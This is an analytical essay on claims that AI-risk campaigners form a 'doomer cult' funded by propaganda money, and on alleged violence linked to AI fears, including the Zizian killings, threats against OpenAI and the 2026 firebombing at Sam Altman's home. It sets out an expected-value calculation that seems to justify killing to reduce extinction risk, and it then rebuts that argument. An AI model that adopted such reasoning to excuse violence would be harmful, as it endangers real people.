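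These people plainly set out to alarm their audience, but view counts don't measure how viewers felt a week later. The newspaper also cites research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety. They found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. Mass anxiety about extinction had apparently not arrived by April 2026, but Verdon was making a prediction and could still be right.

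The residency's organisers knew about the danger of pressuring people. One told Transformer that it is "really hard to run a fellowship that's not an indoctrination camp", and the organisers assured participants that nobody had to post about AI at all. According to Winsome Marketing, Aella wants viewers to act, for instance by calling their representatives, and not just feel anxious. That is a sensible aim, but only a study of the viewers could show whether she achieves it.

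Verdon's philosophy makes his complaint even odder. He regards pain as a signal that a creature's survival is at risk, and he tells rationalists that suffering is not an objective quantity in physics. On that view, anxiety is useful when the danger is real, so he would have to show that AI is safe before he could call the anxiety a harm.

### The same charge against e/acc

Verdon has repeatedly called effective altruism a "death cult", and Dodds found a businessman who called e/acc "a cult" too. In November 2023, e/acc supporters danced under banners reading "ACCELERATE OR DIE" at a party that Verdon's company co-sponsored. Rohan Pandey, an AI engineer who organised an e/acc gathering, described his work as in line with "the fundamental thermodynamic will of the universe". Hendrycks thinks the movement comforts well-paid researchers by telling them "a cosmic story about how they're a hero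 in it". The journalist Robert Evans has called enthusiasm for AI more generally cult-like.

Verdon, who once called e/acc a "meta-religion", told Manifold that it was "not an ideology" but something like a philosophy. He also spoke of "converting people in the real world". His account of his online persona is hard to reconcile with his complaint about psyops. He said he had created an exaggerated character and could post 100 tweets a day, because he saw himself in "a memetic war for real estate in people's minds" that would decide policy. The people who make doomer videos are as entitled to campaign this way as he is.

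E/acc still isn't a cult in any useful sense. The investor Nick Davidov told Dodds that for him it was about solving practical problems, and supporters don't think they need to agree on the theology. Nobody seems to control their money, housing or friendships.

Verdon came closest to a real cult accusation when he said that people in Berkeley's rationalist circles risk being "excommunicated" if they change their minds. That would be relevant evidence, but he named nobody it had happened to. He was also speaking at Lighthaven, the rationalists' own venue, during a conference that mixed doomers with investors and start-up founders. The community let him speak even though, according to one of his interviewers, somebody there had objected to giving him a platform.

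### Sacks and the "doomer cult"

Sacks set out his case on 31 May 2025 in *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*, an episode of the All-In Podcast, which he co-hosts. The discussion began with Amodei's recent warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. Sacks thought nobody could predict this so precisely, and suspected that Amodei was seeking headlines.

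Sacks then described a network linking Open Philanthropy, Anthropic and the Biden administration. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had funded Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. Holden Karnofsky, who set it up, is married to Amodei's sister, who co-founded Anthropic. Several of President Biden's AI officials had since gone to work for Anthropic. Sacks called the groups that Open Philanthropy supports "different fronts to basically the same underlying EA ideology", and said their goal was global control of computing power. In his view, frightening the public is a "tried and true tactic" of people who want more government.

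The marriage and the hires are real and are good evidence that these people know each other, but they don't show that anyone coordinates what the groups say. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who fears that AI could kill everyone, points out in his long reply, *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode* (2025), that Anthropic had hired Republican policy staff too. He also objects that neither Anthropic nor most effective altruist groups were asking for a pause.

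Sacks conceded in the same episode that there was "some nonzero risk" of a superintelligence beyond human control, and said he thought about it "all the time". He put the risk that China wins the AI race at perhaps 30 per cent and the existential risk much lower, and argued that a country which worries only about extinction may lose the race. His disagreement with the doomers here is an ordinary one about probabilities, and because he grants that the danger is real, he can't treat belief in it as the mark of a cult.

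Sacks used the phrase at an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington on 10 June 2025, and Nextgov's *Trump's AI and Crypto Czar touts AI policy* (2025) confirms the date. CIO Dive quotes him as referring to "The doomer cult, or mentality, or whatever you want to call it". He said that it had captured many people's minds and cited as an example the 1,000 AI bills then before state legislatures. He also urged the technology executives in the audience to organise and speak up for their industry.

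Struyk connects the remark to Amodei's forecast in *Trump AI czar hits back at 'doomer cult' and mass-unemployment fears*. Sacks told the conference he did not expect 20 per cent unemployment, because AI replaces pieces of a job more easily than a whole one. In the reports of the speech, he does not accuse anyone of violence or describe how members of the supposed cult live. His phrase "or whatever you want to call it" suggests he was not making a precise claim.

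His example doesn't support even a loose one. Congress was then considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, including laws against hiring discrimination and sexually explicit deepfakes. A legislator can want such laws without having an opinion about extinction. Mowshowitz thinks that Sacks and his co-hosts sincerely confuse these concerns and call everyone who has one of them a doomer. After Barack Obama shared a warning about job losses, Sacks called it "part of an influence operation" by effective altruist billionaires in another 2025 post that Mowshowitz quotes.

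In August 2025, Sacks posted that the doomer narratives "were wrong", as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*. He argued that no single model had raced ahead and improved itself into a superintelligence, that several companies were instead competing closely, and that predictions of mass job losses were overhyped. This was a fair criticism of anyone who had expected a runaway model by that summer. But most doomers had not named a date that early, and close competition between labs is one of their worries, because it gives each lab a reason to hurry.

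### The $1 billion claim

Sacks made his most specific accusation in November 2025, when he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and its "propaganda money", according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who tracks the funding of groups concerned with existential risk. She traces more than $1 billion to a few donors: Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy gave by far the most.

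The funding does exist, but published totals vary widely. Weiss-Blatt herself gave a smaller total in *2023*, a Techdirt review of that year's "AI panic", and AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) gives a figure for Open Philanthropy alone.

| Sum | Where it appears | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $336 million | AlgorithmWatch, September 2025 | Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research |
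| About $500 million | Techdirt, at the end of 2023 | Effective altruist funding for work on existential risk from AI since 2014 |
| $1.6 billion | A host of the All-In Podcast, May 2025 | Money behind a large number of organisations |
| More than $1 billion | Roytburg, November 2025 | Several donors' combined giving to study or reduce existential risk |

Some of the growth since 2023 may come from wider counting. Buterin, for example, appears among the donors in 2025 but not among the funders Weiss-Blatt named for the earlier total. More importantly, these sums include money for university laboratories and technical research, some of it at AI companies, so none of them is an advertising budget. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that for a decade the donors mostly tried to persuade elite institutions, and that videos for the general public are a recent change of strategy. The Future of Life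 Institute, one of the main sponsors of such videos, plans to spend $100,000 a month on them, or $1.2 million a year, which is roughly a thousandth of the figure Sacks used.

Weiss-Blatt has a stronger case when she says the movement is "top down". By her count, Open Philanthropy supplied over 90 per cent of the funds of the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement. A field that depends heavily on one donor may neglect ideas the donor dislikes. Two of the movement's donors, Moskovitz and Tallinn, also have a financial interest because they were early investors in Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who campaigns on AI safety, denies that advocates raise the alarm to help the labs, but told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many of them risk being "too cozy with AI companies".

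As evidence that the money changed public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent in the United States. The poll can't show that the spending caused this gap, because the two countries differ in too many other ways, including their press, their labour markets and the reasons people have to be careful with pollsters. A proper test would compare the change in American opinion after the spending with the change in similar countries where the donors spent little, and would include questions about what people feared.

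On that last point the evidence goes against Sacks. The Seismic Foundation found that people worry least about extinction, so if donors had spent $1 billion to make Americans fear it, they got very little for their money. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made the same objection to Roytburg, arguing that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which "are not the ones the billionaires talk about". Paying someone also does not guarantee that they will agree. Hank Green, a popular science presenter, made a paid video with the campaign group ControlAI but still leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

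Open Philanthropy replied that AI has enormous potential and "some unprecedented risks", and that it supports nonpartisan work to manage them. Adelstein added that the support of wealthy people is no argument against a risk. He answered the cult charge by saying he would like to see a cult devoted to "saving 50,000 lives a year".

### Sacks's remarks in 2026

Sacks kept up the argument in January, warning that pessimism could make the United States lose the AI race, according to Fortune (2026). By April he had launched his own political committee, so he too was raising money to influence the public debate about AI. On the All-In Podcast of 29 May, summarised by Shortform (2026), he answered the fear of job losses by citing an unemployment rate of 4.3 per cent and a 15 per cent rise in advertisements for software engineers over a year.

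This is better evidence than he had offered for the cult or the propaganda campaign. It counts against any claim that mass unemployment had already begun. It doesn't rule out the job losses that Amodei had forecast within five years, and it has no bearing on the risk of extinction.

In August Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues. Fortune replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

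## Violence since 2022 and what it shows

Andreessen wrote in 2023 that the doomers' position "is already calling for physical violence". Most of the incidents that people now cite against the doomers happened later. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from police and prosecutors, not from trials. The alleged attackers had very different aims.

### The Zizians

The deadliest cases involve the Zizians, outsiders' name for a small group around the blogger Jack LaSota, who goes by "Ziz". CBS News' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* describes the members as highly intelligent young computer scientists with radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and AI. Authorities link the group to six deaths.

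The first violence came in 2022 in Vallejo, California, when members of the group allegedly attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind. Lind shot two of them, killing Emma Borhanian. Prosecutors charged Alexander Leatham and Suri Dao with trying to murder Lind and with murdering Borhanian, on the theory that they were responsible for her death (Courthouse News, 2025). The parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, died violently later that year, and investigators have called her a person of interest, according to Newsday.

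Lind, 82, was due to testify against Leatham and Dao, but he was killed on 17 January 2025. Hopkins reported that prosecutors accuse Maximilian Snyder of killing him to silence a witness, and that Snyder pleaded not guilty. Three days after Lind's death, border agents pulled over a car in Vermont, and Teresa Youngblut allegedly opened fire on them. One agent died, and another shot and killed Youngblut's companion, Felix Bauckholt. So two of the six dead belonged to the group, and both died in confrontations that its members had allegedly started.

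The cases have moved slowly. Youngblut could face the death penalty, and in September *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (Keays, 2026) covered the first hearing in more than a year. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reports that LaSota will be her own lawyer in that case, which concerns guns, not the deaths.

LaSota came out of the Bay Area's rationalist scene but turned against it years before the killings. In November 2019 police arrested her and three others at a protest outside a retreat held by the Center for Applied Rationality. The Zizians, a small, isolated group with an apparent leader and a list of enemies, look a lot like the violent groups that Wessinger studied. They are the best evidence that something like a cult has grown up at the edge of the AI-risk world.

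These killings are poor evidence that fear of AI makes people kill. The suspected victims outside the group were a landlord, a member's parents and a border agent, none of whom built AI. The motive of silencing a witness also doesn't depend on any belief about superintelligence.

### Sam Kirchner's alleged threats

Kirchner co-founded the protest group Stop AI in 2024 with Guido Reichstadter. Both men had been involved in PauseAI, but they wanted to break the law in their protests, which PauseAI forbids. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's separate American organisation, told Goldman (2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*), "I kicked them out."

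In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that Kirchner, 27, was threatening to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people". He had also allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another Stop AI leader, during an argument in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing when Goldman wrote in mid-April 2026. Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 after "provocative statements regarding violence".

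Kirchner's case ties an AI-risk group more closely to an alleged threat than any other, because he helped to found and run Stop AI. The public evidence is thin, consisting of what callers told the police and what his former colleagues say about him. Even so, Stop AI had to expel a founder over violence, so it can't treat the danger as coming only from outsiders. But the expulsion is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the group's beliefs leave it no grounds for objecting to violence.

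### The firebomb at Altman's home

*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos 2026), sworn by an FBI agent, gives the government's account of the April attack. At about 3.37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. At about 5 a.m. he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters and hit the glass doors with a chair. Security staff reported that he said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. The police who arrested him found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a three-part document.

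The first part, "Your Last Warning", said that Moreno-Gama had killed or tried to kill Altman. It listed the names and apparent addresses of AI companies' executives, board members and investors. It also said that he had to lead by example if he was going to "advocate for others to kill and commit crimes". The second part dealt with "our impending extinction". The third was a letter to Altman, telling him, if he lived, to take his survival as "a sign from the divine to redeem yourself". Moreno-Gama appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day.

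If the document is his, it is much stronger evidence of motive than anything in the Zizian cases, because the writer fears extinction and targets a man he thinks is bringing it about. The title and the list of addresses suggest that he also hoped to frighten other executives or inspire other attackers. But the complaint summarizes the part about extinction in a single sentence, so readers can't tell from it whose arguments he relied on. The remark about a sign from the divine doesn't come from any well-known argument about AI.

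San Francisco prosecutors charged him with two counts of attempted murder and other felonies (San Francisco District Attorney, *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder*, 2026). He pleaded not guilty on 5 May (Newsday, 2026). He also faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property by explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, a category that includes firebombs under federal law.

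His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case a "property crime, at best". According to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, she told reporters that he had a history of autism and mental illness and had been working at a pizzeria and attending community college. He began seeing a psychiatrist in February, two months before the attack. Courthouse News reported that prosecutors complained the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report, and that Ward said the prosecutors had received everything they were entitled to at that stage.

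By July the defence was saying he had been in acute psychosis. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion (treatment instead of prosecution), but his lawyers were not pursuing it. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to determine whether there was enough evidence for a trial.

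Police may not think he acted alone. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported that in June police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of an accomplice, but if he had one, that would change the picture of him as an isolated young man.

### How close he was to the campaign groups

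Some online commentators called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist", which the group denied. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he joined the group's public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. It adds that he held no role, joined no campaign, attended no event and received no support.

On these facts he was an occasional visitor to a public forum, not an activist. He posted thirty-four messages in two years, fewer than three every two months, though PauseAI confirmed to Duffy that he was still posting there in the weeks before the attack.

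The figures are PauseAI's own, and the group has a reason to play down the connection. One of its moderators also started deleting his messages, as happens with any banned user, until colleagues realised that investigators might need them. Still, investigators can ask Discord for its records, so giving a false count would have been foolish. According to Fortune (2026), Discord also banned him, for "off-platform behavior", which suggests that the company was reacting to what he had done elsewhere.

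According to PauseAI, none of the suspect's messages explicitly called for violence, but its moderators thought one was ambiguous and gave him a warning. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* reports that he posted as "Butlerian Jihadist", a name from the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Anyone trying to get people to a march could have written that, though it sounds sinister now.

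He was blunter in an online exchange with the hosts of *The Last Invention*, an AI podcast, where he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the head of a health insurer. Several months before the attack, he introduced himself on Stop AI's public forum and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" The group says that it gave him a firm yes and that he never posted there again.

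Both groups therefore enforced their rules when he tested them. But one group had an ambiguous message, the other had a strange question, and the podcast hosts had a remark about killing executives. Each might have looked like bravado by itself. Together they suggest he was edging towards violence, but there is no sign that anyone knew about all three.

### Two shootings with weaker links

Early on 12 April, two days after the firebombing, someone fired a shot from a moving car outside Altman's home. According to The Advocate, police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun. That offence involves carelessness and does not imply a political motive.

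Three days before the firebombing, someone had reportedly shot at the home of Ron Gibson, a councillor in Indianapolis who had just backed a plan for a data centre in his district. Gibson said he found a note under his doormat that read "No data centers". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), a week later police had given no details of a suspect or motive. The same article reports that the Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton group that tracks political violence, had counted at least six cases of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres within a year.

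People usually oppose data centres because of electricity bills, noise and disruption, and they can do so without any opinion about superintelligence. The Next Web (2026) reports at least 142 groups organising against them in 24 states. Anyone who adds the Indianapolis shooting to a list of doomer violence is using "doomer" to mean any opponent of the AI industry.

### Who blamed the doomers

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI and a former partner at Andreessen's firm, wrote on X within two days of the firebombing that the doomers should "take a serious look at what they have helped incite". American courts generally treat speech as incitement only if it is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so, and a forecast of extinction falls far short of that standard. Other users of X pointed out that AI executives have made such forecasts too.

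Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, was milder. He told the *San Francisco Standard* that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to lumping all of AI's critics together as "doomers". Duffy reports that Wolfe softened his view after reading Lehane's full remarks, because Lehane had also accepted that people have legitimate reasons to question AI.

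Altman asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" and said in the same post that he sympathised with people who distrust technology. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, also criticised "incendiary rhetoric", without naming a side.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose research into funding had been a source for Sacks, made the most careful version of the charge. She told Goldman that young and anxious followers "can be radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric, even without explicit calls for violence". Her example was a 2024 documentary in which Elmore urges activists to grasp how little time may be left. She said Elmore is "never advocating violence, but is raising the stakes about doom". Weiss-Blatt also regards the November 2025 lockdown at OpenAI as a warning the movement ignored.

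Weiss-Blatt's accusation is much more plausible than Krishnan's because it doesn't require anyone to have wanted an attack. But it is harder to test, because almost any serious cause makes its followers feel that more is at stake, and Weiss-Blatt offers no way to tell which warnings are too frightening to give.

### Whether the belief sets any limit

There is a philosophical argument behind the worry about raised stakes. Imagine someone who judges an action only by the number of lives it can be expected to save. About 8 billion people are alive. If an attack lowered the chance of human extinction by just one in a billion, it would save eight lives on average:

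8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 8

Killing one person would then seem justified. If the believer also counts everyone who might be born in the future, an even smaller reduction in risk would be enough. The stakes outweigh any ordinary objection, so the belief appears to set no limit on what its holder may do.

Some people reply that violence is wrong whatever the stakes. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it is wrong "regardless of what cause someone believes they're serving". Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, called the attack "utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). Someone who holds such a rule rejects violence without calculating its expected value. But many philosophers think moral rules can give way when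 the alternative is a catastrophe, and the doomers predict one. An effective altruist who usually reasons by expected value has to explain why violence is an exception.

Another reply to the calculation is that violence wouldn't stop AI. OpenAI would appoint a new chief executive, its rivals would carry on, and the public would sympathise with the victim. If Yudkowsky is right that only a worldwide ban would work, killing one executive would achieve nothing, and it might increase the danger by discrediting the people asking for a treaty.

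This reply is probably correct, but violence does not always backfire. Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies social movements, told Duffy that radical outbursts have sometimes made a movement's moderates more credible. He thought the opponents of AI were gaining "visibility and leverage" even as people condemned the fringe. But more leverage falls far short of halting AI development, and an attacker can't know in advance how the public will react.

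The campaign groups also forbid violence outright. This doesn't refute the calculation, but a frightened person who is close to violence is a bad judge of whether it will work, and a fixed rule means he doesn't have to decide.

Fear of extinction doesn't itself rule out violence, so the limits have to come from a person's other beliefs. The same is true of people who think that abortion kills children or that a war is killing thousands of innocent civilians. A few of them have turned to violence, but the great majority vote, march and argue. The document found on Moreno-Gama shows that its writer had rejected those limits, but not that the campaigners had taught him to.

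### Whether the warnings caused the attack

Moreno-Gama's parents said that his mental health problems were recent and that he had never harmed anyone. But he joined PauseAI's server about two years before the attack and wrote his "midnight" message two months before he began seeing a psychiatrist. So his interest in the danger of AI probably came before the crisis, although an illness can start long before a patient sees a doctor.

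The illness and the fear may both have contributed to the attack. People in psychosis often build their delusions out of things that already worry them. If that happened here, the illness may explain why he became violent, and the fear of AI why he went to Altman's house. Without the fear, he might have attacked someone else or nobody, and the evidence made public so far doesn't show which.

Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that people too easily confuse groups that want to destroy technology by force with groups that want regulation or a pause. By that distinction, Krishnan's use of "the doomers" is too broad. The distinction is less helpful for classifying Moreno-Gama, who belonged to neither kind of group but allegedly shared the campaigners' fear and used the extremists' methods.

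Lubrano also warned against dismissing people who worry about technology. He cited the Luddites, English textile workers who objected to machines disrupting their lives and turned to violence after nobody listened. PauseAI makes a similar argument for its own existence, saying that without peaceful movements there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone".

This argument is probably partly right, but the cases of 2025 and 2026 give it only limited support. Most Luddites had no vote, and Parliament had banned their unions. Moreno-Gama, by contrast, lived in a democracy where politicians were already arguing about AI, and he allegedly chose to use a firebomb even though he had found two groups that offered him peaceful things to do.

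The best evidence against a strong causal link between the warnings and violence is how few people act on the fear. In the poll that Dodds cites, three-quarters of Americans shared that fear, which would be about 200 million adults. If only one in a hundred of them feels it deeply, that is still 2 million people, compared with one man charged with an attack and another accused of making threats.

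Fear of extinction from AI could still lead a few people to violence. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare violence among people who have this fear with violence among similar people who don't, but there are too few cases to do that reliably. They would also have to account for growing tolerance of violence in general. Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, has found that more Americans now tolerate violence against officials or companies in support of their beliefs, so attacks on AI executives might have increased somewhat without any talk of extinction.

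Covarrubias doesn't think it is fair to blame the AI safety community for the attack. But he accepts that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme acts, and he concludes that "preventing radicalization needs to be an active, ongoing effort". A forum rule against discussing violence is only a small part of that effort. When Moreno-Gama asked Stop AI whether he could discuss violence there, the answer kept the subject off the forum, but it would also have been worth asking him why he wanted to know.
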